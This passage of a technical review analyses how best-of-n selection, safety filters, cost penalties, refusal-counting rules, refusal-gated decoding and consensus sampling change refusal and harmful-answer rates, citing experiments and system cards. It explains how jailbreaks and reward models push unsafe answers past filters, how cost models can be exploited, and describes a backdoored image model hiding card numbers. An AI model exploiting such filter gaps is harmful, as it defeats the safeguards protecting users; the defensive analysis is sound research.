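Best-of-n had a 58.2% failure rate on HEx-PHI, much higher than expected from independent sampling. If every prompt had the same 89.7% chance of a harmful answer and the classifier made no mistakes, all 32 candidates would be harmful only 3% of the time. Either the jailbreak left many prompts with almost no safe candidates, or the classifier often scored a harmful answer above a safe one. More candidates would help with the first problem but not reliably with the second.

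The answers were also limited to 32 tokens, or about two sentences. An answer could count as safe because it opened with a warning and hit the limit before the model gave the instructions. The results are therefore weak evidence about full-length answers.

Qiu and colleagues tested no harmless prompts, so they did not measure over-refusal. A safety score does not measure usefulness, so a bread recipe and a refusal to provide one both count as safe. If the classifier consistently scored refusals even slightly higher, choosing the safest of 32 candidates would raise a 5% refusal rate on such a request to 81%.

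### Filtering first, then ranking

Applying a safety filter before a reward model avoids this problem, because the safety score is used only to remove unacceptable candidates and the reward model then picks the most useful of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analysed this arrangement in a system that abstains if no candidate passes the filter.

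They define safety hacking as returning an unsafe answer that passes the filter. It takes two steps. In the first, contamination, the filter wrongly lets unsafe answers through. In the second, amplification, the reward model picks those answers at a higher rate than their share of the passing candidates.

A calculation with assumed numbers shows how much the choice among candidates that pass the filter can matter. In this example, a model refuses a dangerous request 60% of the time and gives harmful help the other 40%. The filter passes every refusal and catches 95% of the harmful answers, so harmful answers that pass make up 2% of all samples. A system that returned the first passing candidate would give harmful help about 3% of the time. But if a reward model scores every harmful answer above every refusal, the system gives harmful help whenever at least one harmful answer passes. This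 happens 28% of the time with 16 candidates and 73% of the time with 64. With 26 or more candidates, the filtered system gives harmful help more often than a single unfiltered sample would.

Wachi and colleagues proved a general lower limit on the probability of safety hacking. For any reward score t, it is at least

(1 − a)ⁿ − (1 − a − b)ⁿ,

where a is the chance that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and b is the same chance for an unsafe sample. The first term is the probability that no safe passing candidate scores above t. The second removes the cases in which no unsafe one does either. In the cases that remain, the highest-scoring candidate to pass is unsafe.

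In their example, a is 0 because no safe answer ever scores above t, and b is 0.01. The probability of safety hacking is then at least 0.15 with 16 candidates, 0.63 with 100, and 0.99 with 500, so the danger depends heavily on how many samples a system draws.

A matching upper limit shows that safety hacking stays rare if safe answers are much more likely than unsafe ones to get very high scores. This depends on the upper tails of the two groups' scores, so the average accuracy of the filter and the reward model can be misleading. For instance, a filter might pass one unsafe answer per 1,000 samples, and the reward model might score that answer slightly above the safe ones. Both models would look almost perfect in an ordinary test, yet a system with 3,000 candidates would return an unsafe answer 95% of the time. Ordinary reward over-optimisation requires only errors in the reward model, whereas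 safety hacking also requires the filter to let harmful answers through.

Wachi and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which 39% of samples were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the rest failed. They gave the unsafe answers lower true quality but made the reward model's random errors on them five times as large. Safety hacking rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. When they made the errors equally large for both groups, it fell to zero by 32 candidates, so a large number of candidates is not dangerous in itself.

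### Opposite results from two reward models

The main experiment used 714 harmful test prompts from three standard collections: JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench. Qwen2.5 7B generated 256 answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 3 8B filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. A separate HarmBench classifier labeled each selected answer as safe or unsafe. The researchers then replaced Beaver with a newer version of the Skywork reward model that had scored well on RM-Bench, and kept the answers, filter decisions and safety labels the same.

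An unsafe selection can happen in two ways. In what Wachi and colleagues call unsafe-only exposure, every candidate that passes is unsafe, so any ranking would return an unsafe answer. In a competitive win, at least one safe candidate also passes, but an unsafe one gets a higher reward score. The table gives the share of returned answers in each group. The shares may not add up exactly because of rounding.

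| Outcome | One candidate | 256 candidates, Beaver | 256 candidates, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-only exposure | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Competitive wins | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| All unsafe selections | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

Drawing more candidates made it less common for only unsafe answers to pass the filter, because a larger set is more likely to include a safe answer that passes. It also created more cases where safe and unsafe answers both passed and one had to be selected. Beaver selected the unsafe answer in enough of these cases to make the whole system more dangerous. Skywork did so in fewer than half as many cases, so the system became safer.

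The difference probably reflects what the two reward models learned. The Beaver project trained its reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on harm. Used alone, the reward model has little in its training that would lead it to score a refusal above harmful instructions. Many of the safe candidates on these prompts were presumably refusals, but Wachi and colleagues did not count refusals separately, so a competitive win was not necessarily a lost refusal.

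Beaver's reward scores for the selected answers kept rising as n grew. But GPT-5 mini, which the researchers asked to give low marks to unsafe or useless answers, rated the same selections worse. A developer who monitored only Beaver's scores would have seen steady improvement.

All the rates above exclude abstentions, which can hide part of the change. Wachi and colleagues report abstention rates only for a check that used the Beaver reward model and a different filter, ShieldGemma 2B. In that check, the unsafe share of selected answers rose from 12.1% with one candidate to 14.8% with 256, while abstentions fell from 14.2% to 1.3%. If abstentions count as safe, the share of all requests that ended in an unsafe answer rose from roughly 10.4% to 14.6%, an increase of about four points instead of under three.

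An abstention serves the same purpose as a refusal when the request is harmful, so losing abstentions is a drawback. It would be an over-refusal if the request were harmless, but the experiment included no harmless requests, so it does not show how often either filter would block every good answer.

The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes too, and some answers it labelled unsafe may be harmless. This matters less for the comparison between Beaver and Skywork, because both chose from the same labelled candidates. The theory also assumes independent samples and a single round of filtering. Wachi and colleagues suspect that a system that rewrites its answers in response to the scores could more quickly find unsafe answers that the filter accepts, but they did not test this.

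### Limiting the reward model's influence

To limit amplification, Wachi and colleagues applied Huang and colleagues' cautious rule, a weighted random choice, to the candidates that passed the filter. Their version caps extreme reward scores and never picks a candidate that scores below a cut-off.

This limits safety hacking for any number of candidates. The limit depends on contamination (the unsafe share of the passing answers) and on the coverage number described earlier, now measured against the passing answers. If 9% of them are unsafe and the coverage number is 2, the system returns an unsafe answer at most 38% of the time. With a coverage number of 1.1, which is close to random choice, the limit is 18%. These worst-case limits are loose, so a developer would still need to measure the actual rate.

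In the simulation, the cautious rule kept safety hacking between 1.5% and 2.4% at every n. With Beaver, its rate was also closer than plain best-of-n's to the rate from choosing randomly among the candidates that passed the filter. With Skywork, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-n. Skywork's ranking favored safe answers, and the cautious rule weakened this benefit along with the ranking's mistakes. A developer therefore needs to know whether the reward model is better or worse than chance at separating safe from unsafe answers that have passed the filter. Skywork's advantage up to 256 candidates may not hold at much larger n.

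A system can also filter continuations without ranking them. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), the model draws several continuations at each step of an answer, and the system accepts the first whose predicted safety is above a threshold. A small classifier predicts safety from the model's internal activity. Because the system takes the first acceptable continuation instead of the highest-scoring one, extra draws do not favour any particular kind of mistake. Unsafe continuations can still pass the filter.

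If every continuation fails, the system uses the one with the highest predicted safety and continues writing. Wachi and colleagues' system would abstain in the equivalent case, and consensus sampling would abstain when its models do not agree closely enough. The fallback avoids an empty reply to a harmless request, but for a dangerous request it could return an answer that the filter had rejected at every step.

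### Subtracting a cost from the reward

A filter accepts or rejects each candidate on safety. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks candidates by r − λ × c. Here r is the reward score (not the refusal probability), c is a second model's harmfulness score, and λ sets how much weight harmfulness gets. "Lagrangian" refers to Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for finding the best result within a limit.

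Whether a refusal is selected depends on λ. For the pyrotechnic question, the refusal with an explanation had an invented reward of 0.7 and the most detailed answer had 0.9. If the costs are 0 for the refusals, 0.8 for the detailed answer and 0.5 for the other compliant answers, then the detailed answer is selected when λ is below 0.25 and the refusal with an explanation is selected when λ is above 0.25.

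Developers often set such a weight by hand, but Chittepu and colleagues calculate it from a budget for the average cost. They sampled 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts and searched for the λ at which the expected cost meets the budget. The search is simple because, under the ideal selection rule in their theory, raising λ never raises the expected cost. The table shows the results for best-of-20 with Llama 3.2 3B. A lower cost is safer, and negative values are normal on this scale.

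| Budget for average cost | λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No value works | None |

Selection by reward alone met the loosest budget. Tightening the budget from −4.25 to −4.50 required a λ ten times as large, because the system was running out of safer candidates. No value of λ met a budget of −5.00. The penalty only changes which samples the system returns, so it can't help if none of the samples are safe enough.

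Chittepu and colleagues compared penalties of λ = 0, 0.6 (the calculated value) and 2.0 on 1,024 test prompts. According to separate reward and cost models, the calculated value gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods that don't change the model's weights. With no penalty, the answers were highly harmful. A penalty of 2.0 made the answers less helpful and only slightly safer than 0.6 did. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model with both scores, did better than any of the selection methods.

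GPT-4o mini rated the same answers for helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10, and both ratings stayed about the same at all three values of λ. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose two ratings rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models). That is plausible, but another explanation is that the cost models used to select and evaluate the answers may share mistakes, since they probably learned from closely related data. In that case, part of the measured improvement would appear only in the cost models' scores. Human ratings, or labels from an unrelated classifier, would help decide between these explanations.

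The budget also limits only the average cost. If 95 answers out of 100 have a cost of −4.5 and the other five are seriously harmful, with a cost of 5, the average is about −4.0 and the system meets a budget of −4. A developer could therefore meet the budget with a system that gives dangerous help on the few prompts that matter. The budget can also become unsuitable when users' requests differ from those in the calibration set. Chittepu and colleagues suggest recalculating λ on many random resamples of the calibration data and using one of the higher values, but they did not analyse how well this works.

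### A safety budget for each answer

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, limit harmful content in every answer rather than on average. Each answer starts with a fixed safety budget. A cost model scores harmful content as the text is generated, and the system subtracts those scores from the budget. An answer that uses up its budget gets a penalty large enough to rank it below any answer still within budget.

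The InferenceGuard method generates text in blocks of 32 tokens. It samples many versions of each block, keeps the best quarter and continues from those. A small network uses the language model's internal activity to predict whether a partial answer will finish within its budget, so the search can drop bad openings early.

Ji and colleagues proved that an ideal version of this system keeps every answer within budget with probability 1. The proof requires a rule with finite expected cost to exist, which means that a safe answer must be available. It also defines safety by the cost model, so a harmful answer meets the guarantee if the cost model assigns it zero cost.

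The practical version has no such guarantee. If no continuation looks safe after two rounds of sampling, the search continues with the best available. On test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a standard safety dataset, 91.04% of its answers stayed within budget when the underlying model was Alpaca 7B, which has no safety training, and 100% did when it was Beaver 7B v3, which has safety training.

These rates may overstate safety because the same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so any answer that exploited the cost model's mistakes would have counted as safe. Wachi and colleagues used a separate classifier to detect this kind of failure, and a similar check would show how much of the 91% and 100% reflects real safety. Ji and colleagues did not test jailbreaks either, and they leave open whether their theory extends to them.

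They also compared InferenceGuard with best-of-n using a cost penalty and up to 500 candidates. Penalised methods often kept the average cost reasonable, but they still let some answers exceed the budget and lowered rewards by penalising answers that were already safe. This supports the objection to average budgets, though every penalised method used the same λ of 5. A calibrated value, as in Chittepu and colleagues' method, might have done better.

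Another method in the comparison, which chose each token by a penalised score, stayed within budget mainly by writing very short answers. A refusal count could miss this form of unhelpfulness. Like a refusal, a very short answer has a low total under a per-token cost model, so a hard budget may push a system towards saying less even when the request is harmless.

### Choosing the answer least like the original model

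In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) select safer answers without a reward or cost model at selection time. They studied small models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) that had learned to reason about safety from stronger models' written reasoning, a method known as deliberative alignment. When they drew eight answers to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe answer in a single sample produced safe answers more than half the time. This is some evidence that refusals vary between samples in reasoning models, though the study did not test frontier models.

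Pathmanathan and Huang found that a model's unsafe answers tended to resemble its behaviour before safety training. They therefore run each candidate answer through both the original model and the safety-trained one, and measure the cosine similarity between the two models' internal activations at the last token. The system returns the candidate with the lowest similarity.

The table shows the average change from using eight candidates instead of a single sample, across combinations of teacher and student models. Negative numbers are better for attack success, measured on three sets of harmful prompts, while positive numbers are better for the last two columns, which cover school mathematics and general knowledge. The changes are relative, so a 30% reduction would lower an attack success rate of 20% to 14%.

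| Selection by | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Mathematics | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | +1.5% | −0.3% | +2.6% | −1.6% | −1.0% |
| The model's own confidence | +46.2% | +75.5% | +87.2% | +6.0% | −5.8% |
| Difference in token probabilities | −19.1% | −17.0% | −31.9% | −29.8% | −36.4% |
| Difference in internal activity | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% | −7.6% | −11.4% |

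Comparing internal activity reduced attack success by about a third. After further training with reinforcement learning, the reductions were 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%. Llama Guard both provided the reward for that training and judged the answers, so these later figures may overstate the reductions.

Selecting answers by confidence made the models' output much more harmful. By contrast, Shen and colleagues had found that safe refusals had lower entropy, and so greater confidence, than harmful answers. Their models had ordinary safety training, while these student models wrote out reasoning learned from a teacher model before refusing, which could make safe answers less predictable. Developers therefore can't assume that a confident answer is safe.

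The new method seems to depend on the same kind of training. When Pathmanathan and Huang applied it to models with ordinary instruction training, attack success changed by less than 3% on every set. It also gave little extra protection against an attack that rewrites its prompts based on the model's answers. Attack success fell from 68% to 66% for Llama 3.2 1B and stayed at 18% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The loss on harmless questions is larger than Pathmanathan and Huang suggest when they call it minimal. A relative drop of 11.4% in general knowledge would take a model from 70% correct to 62%. On every prompt, the rule favours answers that differ from the original model's behaviour, even where the original model was right. The researchers did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous, so some of the reduction in attack success could come with more over-refusal.

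## Rules that give refusals extra weight

A majority vote or a reward model can discard refusals. To keep them, a developer can let a few refusals decide the result, check for a refusal before sampling begins, or allow the system to return nothing.

### Refusing when k of n candidates refuse

Under the simplest rule, the system refuses if at least k of the n candidates are refusals. With k = 1, one refusal is enough. Suppose the system draws ten independent candidates, and r is 0.3 on harmful prompts and 0.05 on harmless ones.

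| Refusals needed | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample, no rule | 30% | 5% |
| 1 of 10 | 97.2% | 40.1% |
| 2 of 10 | 85.1% | 8.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 61.7% | 1.2% |
| 4 of 10 | 35.0% | 0.1% |
| 6 of 10 (majority) | 4.7% | under 0.001% |

Requiring three refusals out of 10 candidates works better than a single sample on both kinds of prompt, because 3 in 10 is well above the refusal rate on harmless prompts but no higher than the rate on harmful ones. A majority vote requires a higher share of refusals than either kind of prompt typically produces, so it removes refusals from both. Drawing more candidates makes it easier to separate the two kinds of prompt. A system that drew 100 candidates and refused when at least 15 of them were refusals would handle both kinds correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

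The best k depends on how bad each error is and how common harmful prompts are. Lowering k from 2 to 1 also blocks prompts that get exactly one refusal, which are 12.1% of the harmful prompts and 31.5% of the harmless ones. If one prompt in 100 is harmful, k = 1 blocks about 258 more harmless prompts for each extra harmful one, so it is worth using only if a harmful answer is more than 258 times as bad as an over-refusal. By the same calculation, k = 2 is better than k = 3 if a harmful answer is more than 32 times as bad, and k = 3 is better than k = 4 if it is more than about 4 times as bad. A developer might therefore choose k = 1 for questions about toxins and k = 4 for requests for song lyrics.

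The k = 1 rule helps little when the model almost never refuses a harmful prompt. At r = 0.01, ten candidates include a refusal only 9.6% of the time. Raising that to 90% would take 230 candidates, at which point the rule would also refuse virtually every harmless prompt with r = 0.05. The rule also blocks less when refusals are concentrated in some of the harmful prompts. If half had r = 0.6 and half had r = 0, ten candidates would block about half of them, compared with 97% if every prompt had the average r of 0.3.

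A developer also cannot infer a model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from its refusal rate on harmless ones. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, over-refusal and harmful compliance had a correlation of −0.03. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts but gave harmful help on 11.7% of harmful ones. Developers therefore need repeated samples on both kinds of prompt to choose k.

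A low k also magnifies labelling errors. If a classifier wrongly labels 1% of compliant answers as refusals, a veto over ten candidates blocks 9.6% of the prompts that the model always answers. Requiring two refusals reduces that to 0.4%.

Jailbreaks work by pushing r towards zero, so one defence is to raise r again before counting refusals. Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*, did this by deleting random parts of the prompt. The model first answers the full prompt, and the system refuses if that answer is a refusal. If it isn't, the model starts answering several shortened copies, and the system refuses if more than a set share of those answers open with a stock refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer. In tests on open models, this cut attack success from nearly 100% to around 10% or less.

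The researchers advise against refusing after a single failed copy, because deletions can also spoil harmless prompts. "Do you like apples?" might become "Do you apples?", and the model might say it can't answer. Their proof requires the system to delete enough text to remove the whole attack, so a long attack attached to a short request would require deleting most of the prompt.

Vetoes from different safeguards can also add up to a high rate of over-refusal. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) combined seven safeguards around a small open model and set four of them to block only 1% of ordinary instructions. The full stack still refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. The estimate from testing each safeguard separately was 60%. Most of the protection came from a classifier that, on its own, cut the main attack's success rate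 from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards had no clear effect on that attack.

### Checking the model's most probable answer first

Refusal-gated decoding, the method that Howard and colleagues developed for high temperatures, looks for a refusal before the system samples anything. It has three steps:

1. The model begins a greedy answer, which means it takes the most probable token each time. Software compares the opening with a list of known refusal openings.
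2. If the opening stops matching the list, the software discards it and samples an answer at the high temperature as usual.
3. If the opening keeps matching, the model finishes the greedy answer and the system returns it.

The check usually needs only a few tokens, because refusals tend to start the same way. On one set of harmful prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B began 87 of its 91 greedy refusals with "I'm sorry, but I". When the models answered a prompt, the check added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time.

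At temperature 2.0, ordinary sampling preserved an average of 91.9% of the greedy refusals across the seven models, and the gate raised this to 98.3%. The gate made a larger difference when each prompt was sampled ten times. The share of refused prompts that received at least one coherent non-refusal fell from the 14.5%–38.2% given earlier to 1.5%–11.9%. At the more usual temperature of 1.0, the share with the gate was 1.3%–9.6%.

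Howard and colleagues also scored the answers by whether each prompt was harmful. The table shows the results at temperature 2.0 on their largest test set, which has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak.

| Model | Harmful refused: ordinary sampling | Harmful refused: gate | Harmless answered: ordinary sampling | Harmless answered: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.2% | 75.6% | 94.8% | 93.8% |
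| Qwen3.5 9B | 83.9% | 86.7% | 91.8% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 78.7% | 89.2% | 84.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 80.4% | 83.1% | 85.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.6% | 86.2% | 89.7% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 75.7% | 78.1% | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% | 75.7% | 93.0% | 91.9% |

Every model refused more harmful prompts with the gate and answered slightly fewer harmless ones. Part of the large gain for Qwen3.8 came from replacing gibberish, which made up as much as 7% of its ordinary samples and counted as a failure on both measures. The drop in answers to harmless prompts was sometimes larger on other test sets. On harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, the share that Gemma 4 E4B answered fell from 76.6% to 68.5%.

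The gate can only preserve refusals that the model already gives in its greedy answers. Llama's greedy answers were refusals for 73.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, so the gate had no refusal to preserve for the other 26.3%. The gate also preserves unnecessary refusals, which ordinary sampling would sometimes replace with useful answers.

SafeDecoding makes the model itself more cautious by using a second, safety-trained model to steer the first two tokens of its response. Llama with SafeDecoding refused 93.4% of the same harmful prompts but answered only 70.9% of the harmless ones.

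Howard and colleagues did not combine the gate with an aggregation rule, but a developer could run it once before drawing candidates. Suppose r is 0.9, the greedy answer is a refusal, and a reward model always scores compliant answers above refusals. Best-of-16 alone would then refuse only 18.5% of the time, but with the gate it would refuse every time if the gate detected the greedy refusal. At r = 0.3, the greedy answer would probably comply, so the gate would do nothing. The gate therefore mainly protects refusals that are already the model's usual response, whereas a threshold rule with a low k can also protect refusals that appear in only a minority of samples.

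At temperature 2.0, the gate missed 20.3% of Qwen 2.5 7B's greedy refusals, compared with 2.5% of Llama's. Across the seven models, most of the missed refusals opened with a deflection, an objection or a refusal in unfamiliar words. When the gate missed one of Qwen's refusals, the new sample was still a refusal about four times in five, so the overall loss was small. Missed refusals would matter more in a best-of-n system, because with 16 new samples and a reward model that scored compliance higher, the system would often find an answer that complied.

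### Consensus between several models

The threshold rule and the gate both depend on one model's willingness to refuse. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, instead use several models, some of which may be unsafe or under an attacker's control. The developer chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, without having to know which ones they are. The developer also sets R, the maximum number of rounds. Each round has four steps:

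1. The system picks a model at random and samples an answer from it.
2. It calculates how likely each model was to give exactly that answer.
3. It averages the s lowest of these probabilities and divides the result by the average of all of them.
4. It returns the answer with a probability equal to that ratio, or else starts another round.

The system usually rejects an answer that only one model is likely to give, because that answer has a low ratio. If the system accepts no answer in R rounds, it abstains.

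For example, suppose three models receive a dangerous prompt with only two possible answers, "refuse" and "help". Models A and B usually refuse, while model C always helps. The developer sets s to 2.

| | Refuse | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Model C | 0 | 1 |
| Average of all three | 0.567 | 0.433 |
| Average of the two lowest | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Chance of acceptance | 71% | 35% |

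In one round, the system samples a refusal 56.7% of the time and accepts 71% of those refusals, so it returns a refusal 40% of the time. It returns help 15% of the time and abstains the other 45%. With more rounds, it abstains less often and returns both refusals and help more often.

| Rounds | Refuses | Helps | Abstains | Guaranteed limit on helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 15% | 45% | 15% |
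| 2 | 58% | 22% | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 70% | 26% | 4% | 60% |

The last column comes from the paper's main theorem. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, whatever the developer counts as unsafe. Models A and B help 15% of the time on average, so the limit is 15% for one round and 60% for four. The guarantee is more useful when safe models rarely fail. If their average risk were 0.1%, the limit for ten rounds would be 1%.

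A system that picked one of the three models at random would help 43% of the time. One that took an answer from each model and followed the majority would help 28% of the time, only slightly more often than consensus sampling with four rounds. In this example, consensus sampling's main advantage comes from abstaining when there are few rounds.

Abstention makes the system help less often with harmless prompts. If the prompt were harmless and the two columns of probabilities were swapped, A and B would help 85% of the time on average, while the system would help only 40% of the time with one round and 70% with four.

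### What consensus sampling needs

The system has to calculate the probability of a whole answer under every model. This is possible with open models, but a company's public service may not provide the necessary figures. The calculation is harder for reasoning models because many chains of thought can lead to the same final answer, and the answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of reaching it through each chain.

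The safe models also have to give the same answers with similar probabilities, which Kalai and colleagues call overlap. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 20%, the system abstains at most 35% of the time after 10 rounds and 12% after 20. Overlap can be tiny for long texts, because small differences in wording and punctuation multiply over hundreds of tokens. High overlap is more realistic for yes-or-no decisions and other constrained answers. Short stock refusals may therefore overlap more than detailed instructions, so the system could refuse or abstain on many harmless requests for long answers.

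Drawing repeated samples from one model doesn't provide the same protection. Copies of a model assign the same probability to any answer, so the ratio is always 1 and the system accepts its first sample. The theorem still holds, but it only guarantees that the risk is no higher than the original model's. Kalai and colleagues suggest giving a model different system instructions to create some variety, though any weakness in the shared weights could still affect every version.

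Separate models can share weaknesses too. Some jailbreaks work on models from many developers, and there may then be too few safe models for the guarantee to mean much. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to be more useful against backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in particular models. The limit also applies to each prompt separately, so the risk adds up if a user asks repeatedly.

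Their main practical test was about hidden messages in images, not refusals. Two of the three sources were the same ordinary image model, and the third hid a credit card number in each picture. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. The conditions were favourable, because the two ordinary sources overlapped completely and the third gave its own pictures a probability of 1, which made them easy to reject. The test does not show how well the procedure works when separately trained language models have low overlap.

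### Replacing abstention with an answer

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant, reliable consensus sampling, that never abstains. If every round fails, the system keeps up to s of the rejected answers, choosing those with the highest acceptance ratios. For each one, it adds up the probabilities the models gave it, leaving out the s lowest, and returns the answer with the largest total.

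In simulations where fewer than half the models were unsafe, switching from ordinary consensus sampling to the variant cut the abstention rate from 71.8% to zero. The share of runs that returned an answer from a safe model, which the paper calls the "safe rate", rose from 20.4% to 82.9%. The share that returned an answer from an unsafe model also rose, from 7.8% to 17.1%, so the variant made the system less safe if abstaining counts as safe. The answers that users received did improve, since the share of them that came from safe models rose from 72% to 83%.

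These figures show which model wrote the answer, not whether the answer was harmful. The researchers also simulated the unsafe models by altering the output probabilities of ordinary models, so the results may not apply to real models under attack.

The example with models A, B and C shows the same drawback. With one round, the variant always returns its only sample, so it helps 43% of the time instead of 15%. With two rounds, it helps 39% of the time instead of 22%. If it rejects one refusal and one helpful answer, it returns the helpful one, because model C gives "help" a probability of 1 and no model gives "refuse" more than 0.9.

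The paper proves a limit on risk that includes a term for runs where every round fails. This term becomes negligible as the number of rounds grows, provided the models overlap enough. In the simulations, however, the ordinary method abstained in most runs, and where it would abstain, the variant has to return a rejected answer. The paper also describes a compromise in which the system randomly chooses between abstaining and returning a rejected answer.

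### Reward models that can reject every candidate

Ordinary best-of-n always returns an answer, even if every candidate is bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, trained a reward model that can reject the whole set. Annotators choose the best answer or reject them all, and the reward model scores rejection as 0. An annotator would probably prefer an answer with a positive score to no answer.

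A fixed cut-off of 0 becomes less reliable as n grows, so Rho and Lee raise it with n. They collect scores on prompts where the model rarely produces a good answer, then set the cut-off so that the best of n answers is no more likely to pass than a single answer was at 0. For example, if 10% of single answers scored above 0, the cut-off for 32 candidates would let through about the top 0.3% of single answers.

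Rho and Lee tested this on film reviews, counting an answer as acceptable if a separate model judged its sentiment to be positive. With a cut-off of 0, the number of unacceptable answers that the system wrongly accepted rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32. The higher cut-offs reduced this number to 63 when the system drew up to 32 candidates in two batches, but the share of acceptable answers it accepted fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. When they kept the cut-off at 0 and stopped as soon as an answer passed, generation was 22% faster, but the system wrongly accepted 225 answers. The reduction in errors therefore came from the higher cut-offs, not from the option to reject every answer.

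The effect on refusals would depend on what annotators consider acceptable. If they rejected all dangerous instructions, the system could withhold an answer even when none of the candidates refused. If the reward model wrongly gave dangerous instructions a high score, the system could still choose them over an acceptable refusal. If every candidate needlessly refused a harmless prompt, the system might reject them all and pass the request to a person. Rho and Lee suggest a similar use in customer service, but they did not test refusals or dangerous requests.

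### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Guarantee | Main cost | Effect on harmless requests | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if k of n refuse | Exact rates if r is known and samples are independent | n samples | More over-refusal as k falls | Mostly calculation, plus tests of a related jailbreak defence |
| Refusal-gated decoding | None | 2–4% longer response time | Preserves greedy over-refusals | Seven open models on harmful and harmless prompts |
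| Consensus sampling | At most R times the average risk of the s safest models | Several models and their probabilities | Abstains often if overlap is low | Proofs, a simulation and 30 image prompts |
| Reliable consensus sampling | The same limit plus a term for failed rounds | Similar to consensus sampling | Never abstains, but may still refuse | Proofs and simulated models |
| Acceptability threshold | None for safety | New preference data and up to n samples | Rejects many acceptable answers | Film-review sentiment |

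Refusal-gated decoding has the best evidence on actual refusals and adds little delay, so it is the easiest rule to recommend for a system built on one model. It does not make the system more cautious than the model's greedy answer, but a threshold rule can if the model refuses harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. A developer could use both by running the gate first and then counting refusals among the candidates, but the system would then refuse a harmless prompt whenever either rule did.

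Consensus sampling has the strongest guarantee, but it addresses a different danger: that one of several models is compromised. It is hard to justify for long answers until developers can show that safe models' outputs overlap enough to avoid constant abstention. An acceptability threshold could help when every candidate is bad, but it needs testing on dangerous requests before developers rely on it for safety.

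## Safety testing of deployed parallel-sampling systems

Most experiments described so far used open models and selection rules chosen by the researchers. OpenAI and Google sell products that also process a question several times in parallel before returning one answer. The main public evidence on the safety of these products comes from system cards and model cards, in which developers describe their pre-release tests. These cards reveal little about how the products choose an answer.

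### OpenAI's Pro settings

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 Pro as the company's reasoning model, GPT-5 thinking, in a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". This could mean best-of-n, a vote or a model that merges several drafts, and these methods could affect refusals in opposite ways. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT Enterprise lists two versions, "Pro Standard" and "Pro Extended", and describes them by reasoning effort.

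OpenAI called the safety results for GPT-5 thinking "strong proxies" for GPT-5 Pro and did not rerun those evaluations in the parallel setting. It made an exception for biology, where the model was already near the company's threshold for dangerous capability and extra computation could raise its scores.

The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) takes the same general approach, but OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately where it thought the parallel setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. On a test of biochemistry knowledge, Pro scored 39.3%, compared with 32.3% for GPT-5.5 and 31.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The parallel setting added about five times as many points as the upgrade from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5. On 60 questions about practical laboratory work, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80%, while Pro scored 81.67%, one question above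 it. Both also did slightly better than earlier models at breaking into real web applications.

These are all capability tests. The tables for disallowed content, harmful image requests, mental health conversations and prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads) have results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but not for Pro, so they do not show whether the parallel setting changes refusals.

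The laboratory questions could help answer this, because models refuse some of them. OpenAI calculates one score that gives no credit for refusals and another that counts them as correct, so the gap between the scores is roughly the refusal rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these scores as 63.3% and 90.0% for GPT-6 Astra, so the model refused about 27% of the questions. OpenAI gave only one score for GPT-5.5 Pro. If it published both scores for a model and its Pro setting, readers could compare their refusal rates on the same 60 questions.

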